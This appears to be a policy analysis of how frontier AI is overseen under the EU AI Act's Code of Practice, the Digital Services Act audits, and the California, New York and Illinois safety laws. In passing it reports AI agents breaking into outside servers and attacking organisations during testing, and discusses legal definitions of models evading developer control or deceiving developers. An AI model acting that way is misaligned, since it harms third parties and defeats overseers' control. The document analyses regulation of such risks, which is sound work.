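The European Commission reports that more than 70 organisations attended the December 2024 workshop. This figure is not a count of evaluators, because the network includes industry and government bodies as well as research institutes. The 20 organisations chosen in 2026 better indicate how many have relevant experience, although the Office also accepted applicants known for their policy work, and some capable evaluators may not have applied.

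A rough calculation shows what 20 could do. Suppose 12 developers, as many as Epoch AI counted above the compute threshold in mid-2025, each release two models a year that need outside tests for all four specified risks:

12 × 2 × 4 = 96 evaluations a year

That is about five evaluations for each organisation. If each evaluation took 20 business days, the Code's usual minimum, an organisation would spend less than half the year testing, so the requirement isn't obviously impossible to meet.

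But evaluators specialise. If only three of the 20 could test models for biological weapons risks, each would have to do eight such evaluations a year. That would take 160 business days and leave little time to improve its methods. Companies also tend to want their tests in the same few weeks before a release.

Embedded evaluation needs many more people. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI to study one part of one risk. Putting a team of that size at all 12 developers, working continuously as Charnock and colleagues recommend, would require 72 specialists. Companies also seem to keep choosing the same few organisations. METR takes part in four of the six projects in the table, two of them with Redwood Research, while Apollo and Transluce take part in one each.

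The scarcity of evaluators also affects how strict the AI Office can be. Setting its minimum scores too low would let weak evaluators satisfy the requirement, but setting them too high would leave fewer organisations qualified and allow more companies to use the Code's exemption for those that fail to appoint an evaluator.

The evidence on independence is more worrying than the evidence on numbers. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum depend on the same network of donors linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. People also move between evaluators and AI companies, and among the evaluators themselves. For example, the head of Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce.

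These ties don't prove that anyone has softened a finding, and METR has published unwelcome results about both Anthropic and OpenAI. In a field this small, most people who know how to test frontier models have worked with somebody who builds them. But because of the shared funding, hiring three evaluators may not provide three independent views.

The Forum has a standard for such problems, AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in it. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose when a competitor owns part of them, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

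Some of these gaps are easy to close. An evaluator could bar its staff from negotiating a job with a company while they are testing its models, and Apollo Research already excludes people with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. A possible acquisition can raise the same concern as a job offer. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

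Bak-Coleman's most important objection is that an evaluator may be lenient because it wants the company to invite it back. Even an evaluator that takes no money from the company has this incentive, and no disclosure rule removes it. The only real remedy is for someone other than the company to choose the evaluator, which neither the Code nor the AI Office's scoring scheme provides for.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly concludes that, across the field, even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would remain reliable despite deception. Most of the work in the table would be closer to the lowest level than the highest.

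### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests showed that the Office now expected providers to have checked whether their models were in scope, prepared their documents and, if necessary, appointed a representative. It asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

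The whistleblower channel may be especially useful for external evaluation, because an employee could use it to reveal that a company had withheld a model version from its evaluators, who might never discover this otherwise.

Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model if documents are not enough to establish whether the provider has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work, which avoids the main weakness of the Code's system, where the company chooses the evaluator. There is no public sign that the Commission has used this power yet, and its experts would have to come from the same small field as the companies' evaluators.

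Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives the Commission misleading information or refuses it access to a model for an evaluation.

The summer's hacking incidents will probably be the first serious test. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. In October, the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

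The Act may not cover what happened. It exempts research, and lawyers quoted in October questioned whether it applies to incidents during testing. Constantin (2026) notes the same objection in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission has a reasonable argument, because Article 55 explicitly covers systemic risks from a model's development. Its case would be stronger if the models involved came from the same initial training run as models already on sale, since the Commission's guidelines treat them all as one model. If the models were entirely new and had never been on the market, the companies could argue that the Act didn't yet apply to those models, however much damage the models had done outside the laboratory.

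## The Digital Services Act: a yearly audit covering every category of risk

The Code of Practice requires outsiders to test models, but no outside auditor has to check whether a provider followed its own safety framework or overlooked a risk. The EU already requires this kind of check for the largest online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, they must assess a fixed set of risks every year, including risks to fundamental rights, and pay an independent auditor to check whether they have complied with the law.

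### Who is covered, and for which risks

The DSA's upper tier consists of "very large" platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates once they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The list in Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, includes services from Meta, Google, TikTok, AliExpress and Zalando. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, bringing the total to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. A platform stays in the tier as long as it keeps enough users, regardless of how old its technology is.

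Article 34 requires these services to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and also before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Hacker and colleagues describe four categories:

- the spread of illegal content, and illegal activity carried out through the service
- harm to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and media pluralism
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
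- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors, and physical or mental well-being

Every designated service must consider all four categories of risk. An online marketplace must consider elections as well as counterfeit goods, though it may reasonably conclude that its effect on elections is small. Each service must also examine how its advertising, content moderation, use of data and recommender systems (the software that chooses what each user sees) affect these risks.

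Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce these risks. For example, the European Commission complained in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* that the shopping site Temu had done too little about the risk of illegal products.

The companies still have a lot of discretion, because the law doesn't define how much discrimination or election interference is too much. But a platform can't leave fundamental rights out of its assessment, whereas a signatory of the Code can stop after an initial search.

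### What the auditor checks

The Article 37 audit is a compliance audit covering all the company's due diligence duties under the DSA, plus any commitments it has made under the DSA's codes of conduct. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round. Only a few concern systemic risk. Most are about matters such as handling complaints, labelling advertisements and publishing statistics.

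The company chooses and pays its auditor. Under Article 37(3), the auditor can't have provided other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to provide any for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee can't depend on the result. It also needs expertise in risk management and the technical ability to audit algorithms. The company must give it access to relevant data and premises. According to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*, the company must also verify that its auditor is capable and independent. The company therefore makes the first check on its auditor, although it has the most to gain from a lenient one.

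The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is simply "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures. The company then has a month to adopt an implementation report. In that report, it must either accept the recommendations or explain why it refuses them and describe any alternatives. It must send the audit and implementation reports to the Commission and publish them without confidential material.

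A negative opinion doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. The Commission makes its own findings and can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the recitals of the audit rules (available on Lexaris), audits are only one of several sources regulators can use.

### The audit record

Companies published the first round of reports in late 2024 and the second in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares them. KPMG is one of the main DSA auditors, so it is partly describing its own work.

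| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 | 19 |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The figure of 16 comes from KPMG's later percentage. An earlier article by KPMG counted 18 negative opinions in the first round.

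The overall opinions sound alarming but reveal little, because failing one duty is usually enough for a negative result. Suppose a company has 100 duties and a 6% chance of failing each, independently of the others. Its chance of passing them all is

0.94^100 ≈ 0.002

or about one in 500. The social network X even received a negative overall opinion in the second round without failing any individual duty, because the Commission had so many open investigations into it. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, but their auditor gave no overall opinion.

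The results for individual duties are more useful. In the second round, auditors most often failed companies on Article 16(5), which requires platforms to promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. The share of negative opinions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%. The share rose from zero to 23% for the duty to prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in spotting illegal content. Transparency reporting improved, and negative opinions on recommender systems disappeared.

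The overall improvement is less certain than it looks. The percentages for individual duties add up to 100 without counting the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, and these include some of the most disputed ones. KPMG's results for the risk duties in the second round do include them:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
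| Consider what influences them, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep supporting documents, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were much readier to approve a company's record-keeping than its handling of the risks themselves.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the third round's first reports on 1 December 2026, when the round was still incomplete. Companies that had treated AI as an emerging threat in 2025 now considered generative AI across all their risks. Google, for instance, added risks from people using AI when they are thinking about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

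### How closely the auditors looked

Three large accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all 19 and finds that the auditors mostly checked whether companies had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to some countermeasure. Only X received negative opinions on Articles 34 and 35, and its auditor was FTI Consulting, not one of the three large firms.

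Part of the problem, according to Holznagel (2025) in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, is that EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. EY therefore relied on Facebook's own definitions of vague terms where they existed. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook defined "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year. The public benefits from learning this definition, but an auditor that accepts it can't conclude that it is too lenient.

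The same approach can miss a visible failure. Very large platforms must offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, and campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't keep users' choice of that feed. EY didn't mention the problem. Like KPMG and Deloitte, it also expressly declined to give any assurance on the design or operation of algorithms.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three duties involving algorithms. One duty bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. YouTube's auditor reported that the company classified adults and minors with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure or method. Meta's auditor accepted the age users had stated, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. TikTok's auditor admitted that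 it couldn't verify how the recommender system had behaved throughout the year. TikTok received a worse result than companies whose auditors faced similar difficulties but didn't acknowledge them.

Solarova and colleagues studied only four public reports from the first round, and confidential annexes may contain more testing. Their proposed remedy is still sensible. Auditors could create accounts that behave like children and adults, record the advertisements each receives and compare them. This would test the platform's behaviour directly instead of relying on its documents. Companies' own explanations aren't always reliable. In earlier research, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", though those accounts had never commented.

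Weak auditing extends to the more straightforward transparency duties, as well as difficult questions about algorithms or rights. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all 19 first-round audits and found significant discrepancies in how companies carried out these duties.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the digital services acts first risk assessments* notes that many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms. An industry group that includes the three large firms advised auditors that in many cases they should not give an opinion on a duty while the Commission was investigating the company's compliance with it. Its stated reason was that the Commission might have evidence the auditor hadn't seen. As a result, four platforms received no conclusion on their main risk duties in the first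 round, and EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook alone.

Holznagel argues convincingly that nothing in Article 37 allows these gaps. An auditor has to judge the evidence it can obtain, even if someone else may know more. The gaps also remove independent scrutiny where there is most reason to suspect a breach.

FTI did judge the duties under investigation at X. It found, for instance, that X had a policy of leaving borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people, and treated this purely as a safeguard without considering that it might also create risks. X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's open investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree. X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

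Albert asks whether this is "audit capture", meaning that auditors have come to depend on the companies they examine. X's motive isn't documented, and changing auditors can protect independence. After the change, though, the audit no longer included a critical assessment. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors two years in a row, which is some evidence that companies don't always drop an auditor that fails them.

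The Code's evaluators face the same pressure, but the DSA has the advantage of requiring companies to publish their audits. Anyone can read what FTI wrote about X and see that BDO didn't address it.

### Two ideas of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues prefer the DSA's idea of systemic risk to the AI Act's. Article 34 of the DSA gives an open-ended list of systemic risks instead of a general definition. The DSA doesn't require a risk to be specific to the most advanced services or to affect the EU market, although both laws rest on the EU's power to regulate that market. The DSA also addresses harm that spreads among a platform's users, while the AI Act addresses harm that passes from a model into the products built on it.

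Hacker and colleagues test the laws on three harms. The DSA handles discrimination most easily, because Article 34 covers it explicitly. Under the AI Act, someone has to show that discrimination is worse with the most advanced models, and the evidence is mixed. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, but one study found that implicit bias increased with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies under the Act, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. Their conclusion is plausible, but a provider could dispute it for each new model.

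False statements by AI fit the AI Act less well, since newer models tend to make fewer of them. In one study, the rate fell from 40% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-4. To count as systemic, the remaining errors would have to do more harm, perhaps because they are more convincing. The DSA covers false claims about candidates or voting, but only on a designated service.

The AI Act covers environmental damage better than the DSA does. The most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy, which helps show that the harm is specific to them. The DSA doesn't mention the environment, so it can cover such damage only through its effects on health or fundamental rights.

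The DSA therefore covers more of the harms that the Code's critics care about, but its list of risks is open and it does not define systemic risk, so it is hard to say when a local harm becomes systemic. Hacker and colleagues cite scholars who fear that political pressure and negotiation with platforms will decide the question. The missing definition also helps explain why the audits are shallow. An auditor can check easily whether a company kept its documents, but not whether it reduced a risk to civic discourse "effectively" when nobody has agreed what that means.

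### What carries over to AI models

The record shows that a law can require large companies to assess risks to fundamental rights every year and have an outsider review the work, but it hasn't shown that the audits reduced discrimination or protected elections. A positive opinion on Article 34 or 35 has often confirmed little more than that the company had a process.

The audits of how companies protect minors suggest a way to improve this. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on a separate DSA duty to protect minors, and in the third round most companies compared their practices with them. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that reasoning, which shows that an auditor can take a position on a conflict between two rights. Methods for auditing the other categories are also developing.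 Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) discuss the strengths and weaknesses of quantitative and qualitative methods for auditing systemic risks, including those to human rights.

A yearly compliance audit could reveal that a model's provider had skipped a promised test, or had dismissed the risk of discrimination without looking for it. But it couldn't replace external evaluation. The first DSA audits covered a period that began in August 2023, and companies published them in November 2024. A provider can release a model and replace it in 15 months. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, outsiders need to find out before release, and an accounting firm that is good at checking procedures may have no virologists to test for that.

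Outsiders can also investigate a platform by opening an account, and the platform can see what happens on its service. A model's provider often can't see how its customers use the model, so an audit of the provider alone would miss, for example, much of the discrimination that occurs when customers use the model in hiring.

The user threshold would also work badly for general-purpose AI, since it would miss dangerous models with few users, including those that a company uses only internally.

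### When a model is part of a very large platform

The two laws overlap when a company builds a general-purpose model into a designated service. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the company is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties by managing the risks under the DSA, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. A model helping someone make weapons could be one such risk, since the DSA's categories were written for online services. Hacker and colleagues argue that the presumption makes sense only if the company studies the model and the platform together. For example, a search engine that puts AI-written answers above its results can show one model's error to millions of people.

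ChatGPT will test this arrangement. The European Commission has designated it as a search engine and given OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. Many conversations involve no web search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess under Article 34. If they are right, OpenAI will have to examine its chatbot's effects on fundamental rights even if it does not consider them systemic under the Code. Approved outside researchers will also be able to request data. If the first audit takes as long as it did for the original platforms, the public will see it in about spring 2028.

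X shows how a company can minimise the overlap. The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of people without their consent. In its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce. Scott and Jahangir point out, however, that it mostly discussed images made with AI outside X. An auditor should challenge that omission, but one following the industry group's advice would give no opinion while the investigation continues.

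## California, New York and Illinois: tiers by developer size and catastrophic harm

The Digital Services Act assigns platforms to its upper tier by their number of users. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act instead set tiers by the computing power used to train a model and then by its developer's revenue. The three state laws share most of their wording and cover only disasters above a stated size. Illinois will require a yearly external audit from 2028, while California and New York only require large developers to disclose how far they involved outsiders.

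The states moved first because Congress hadn't acted. In 2025 the US Senate rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that state legislators hoped their own bills might become national standards by default. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that this has now happened, because a company that releases a leading model nationwide will operate in all three states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, instead describe an "emerging patchwork". The evidence partly supports each view, since the three laws' thresholds and definitions match almost word for word but their deadlines and audit requirements differ.

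| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
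| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside testing of models | Disclosed, not required | Disclosed, not required | Disclosed, not required |
| Outside compliance audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

### Compute, then revenue

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general output and adapt to a wide range of tasks, so a protein model such as ESM3 would probably fall outside this definition too. Kumar and Manning forecast that the higher threshold will cover about a third as many models as the AI Act's at the end of 2026.

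Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York originally classified developers by their computing, but an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

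Revenue is easier to check than compute, and a revenue threshold puts the paperwork on companies that can afford it, but revenue doesn't measure danger. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and stay in the lower tier because it has nothing to sell yet. If a large company controls the start-up, the parent's revenue counts and the start-up moves up, but a minority stake without control doesn't count. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2027 also doesn't become "large" until January 2028.

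Unlike the European Commission, no state agency can extend the rules to a dangerous model that falls below the numerical thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general change the definitions directly.

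The laws also treat modified models more leniently than the EU does. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. A company that uses 5 × 10^25 operations to retrain another firm's frontier model would therefore probably have no duties under either law. The Illinois wording is slightly looser and could be read as counting the original training run towards the total.

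### What each tier owes

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
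| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| File an ownership statement and share the cost of supervision (New York and Illinois) | No | Yes |
| Hire a compliance auditor (Illinois, from 2028) | No | Yes |

The basic transparency report contains little more than product information: the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Most of the substantive requirements concern the safety framework, in which a large developer must describe how it sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, protects unreleased parameters, responds to incidents and uses third parties to assess its models. The developer must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

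The lower tier is weaker than the table suggests because, in all three laws, the civil penalties for missing reports and false statements apply only to *large* frontier developers. The start-up with $5 billion in the bank must report a critical safety incident, but these laws set no fine if it does not.

The fines are also small for the companies that do face them. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would risk at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue, for a first violation, compared with up to $600 million, or 3%, under the AI Act. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might deter such a company more.

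The state laws are clearer than the AI Act on internal use. A large developer must manage catastrophic risks from models it runs only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must normally send the state a summary of its assessments every three months. A developer can specify another "reasonable schedule" itself in California, but needs the agreement of the state's office in New York.

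### What counts as catastrophic

The three laws have no general idea of systemic risk. They define a "catastrophic risk" by the size of the harm and by what the model does to cause it. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

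- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count, nor does lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price isn't property damage. A cyberattack that caused $200 million in repairs and cut the victim's market value by $5 billion would fall well short of the threshold.

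These conditions make the definition narrower than the Code's four specified risks, even where they cover the same subjects. The Code's cyber offence risk includes a model that helps human hackers find and exploit flaws, but the state laws count a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a model to help attack a power grid but directed every step itself, the attack would seem to fall outside the clause, regardless of the number of deaths.

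"Single incident" is also hard to apply because none of the laws defines "incident." If an unsupervised model defrauded 600,000 people of $2,000 each, the loss would be $1.2 billion, but it is unclear whether that would count as one incident or 600,000.

The definition affects which incidents developers must report to the states. A reportable "critical safety incident" is one of four things: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; theft of, or tampering with, the model's parameters that leads to death or injury; loss of control of the model that leads to death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

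OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026. As far as anyone has reported, the break-in injured nobody and caused less than a billion dollars of damage. On those facts, OpenAI would have to report it only if the agents had also deceived the company in the way the definition describes. A reporting system meant to give early warning could therefore miss one of the best-known warnings so far. Developers may report more than the law requires, but states can't rely on them to do so.

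### The audit clause, from SB 1047 to Illinois

In 2024, California nearly enacted SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits from January 2026 for developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's safety duties, and the developer would have published a redacted report and sent a copy to the attorney general.

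Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then set up a working group. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), supplied the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the new bill as "much narrower" than its predecessor. Despite Newsom's complaint, SB 53 kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test, which excludes still more small developers.

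A July 2025 version of SB 53 still required yearly audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed them before passing the bill. New York's bill also lost its original audit requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* lists audits among the features that advocates wanted but couldn't keep in either state.

Only disclosure requirements remain in California and New York. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and its transparency reports must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may lawfully report that none did. But it has to comply with its own framework, so if it promises that outsiders will test every new model for biological risk, breaking the promise can cost it up to $1 million.

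This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already hedge their commitments to external evaluation, which would make it hard for a prosecutor to prove a breach.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is slightly too harsh, because the state also gets incident reports and summaries of internal risk. But all of that information comes from the company or its employees, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer or test a model.

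New York could go a little further without new legislation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the supervising office consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The office could probably make developers explain in detail what their outside evaluators saw. Using the same power to make them hire an auditor would be harder to justify, since an audit is neither a report nor a publication.

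### What the Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* revives much of SB 1047's clause, in places almost word for word. A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal use and false statements. This requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large.

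The Illinois audit is a compliance audit, not an external evaluation. The developer writes most of the standard that the auditor will apply. The auditor should notice if the developer skipped a test it promised in its framework, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to run any tests or judge whether the promised tests were enough. The same limit has weakened audits under the Digital Services Act, where accountants often accepted platforms' own definitions.

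Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor apparently doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident to the state. The audit still covers how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework must include this. Another clause suggests that legislators wanted audits to cover reporting too. It lets Illinois accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if that law requires equivalent audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting.

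The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the Illinois law doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor or explicitly ban the auditor from selling it other services. A large consulting contract might count as a financial interest, but the Illinois law doesn't specify whether it does.

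Auditors are entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Some of these restrictions are sensible when the documents describe how a model could be stolen. If auditors could take no notes or copies at all, however, they would have to justify their findings from memory.

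The report must describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act also gives the attorney general and the supervising agency access on request "with redactions", although another clause protects any unredacted copy they hold from public disclosure. It would be strange if the regulator had to enforce the law from a copy with the trade secrets blacked out, and the agency could usefully settle before 2028 whether the state can see the full report.

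Failing to have an audit is itself a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million for the first offense. An unfavorable audit carries no automatic penalty, but it would give the attorney general good evidence that the developer had not followed its framework.

MultiState sees the late start as time to build the expertise the audits will need. This is a fair reason, since News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers who want compulsory audits are still learning what the job involves. The Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist yet for frontier AI. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes separate new measures in California on auditor standards and a public register.

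The first useful audit reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029, because the Illinois duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, and the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The reports should be informative beyond Illinois, because Section 10 repeats most of what California and New York require.

### Discrimination, privacy and manipulation

The Code of Practice at least requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four it specifies. The state laws have no such requirement, so a developer can comply fully without ever considering discrimination.

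If a frontier model rejected qualified applicants from one minority across thousands of employers, the harm wouldn't be catastrophic under any of the three laws, even if the victims lost more than a billion dollars in wages between them. The model wouldn't have helped with a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes or evaded anyone's control. A campaign of personalised messages that swung an election wouldn't count as catastrophic either.

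The definition covers small parts of these subjects. An AI agent that breaks into a database on its own and steals medical records has carried out a cyberattack, and one that manipulates people into sending it money may have committed theft by false pretences. These laws count such acts only if they cause enough deaths or damage, so loss of privacy by itself never counts.

All three laws provide that their duties apply in addition to obligations under other law, so a developer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its catastrophic-risk framework. But much of that other law is aimed at whoever uses the model. The Illinois Human Rights Act, for instance, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and applicants.

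California's law also overrides new local rules on frontier developers, but only where they concern catastrophic risk, so a city could still legislate on bias. Illinois goes further by making the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state. Chicago could probably still regulate employers that use AI, but an ordinance requiring frontier developers to test their models for bias would be open to challenge.

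### Whether the narrow scope is justified

The main attraction of these definitions is certainty. A developer knows from the start which harms its framework must cover, and an auditor knows what to look for. The EU's definition of systemic risk, by contrast, has led to years of argument about whether discrimination is "specific to high-impact capabilities", a question that doesn't arise under California's definition.

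California's legislators also wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53 that they wanted early warning of serious harm from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They acknowledged that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law. The bill's narrow scope helped it politically. The governor had vetoed SB 1047, but the state senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none, and New York and Illinois could then copy a law that had been enacted.

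CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a similar pattern internationally, with governments and companies increasingly agreeing on the broad outline of frontier regulation but still disagreeing about key definitions and scope. Starting with the harms that almost everyone fears is a reasonable response to that disagreement.

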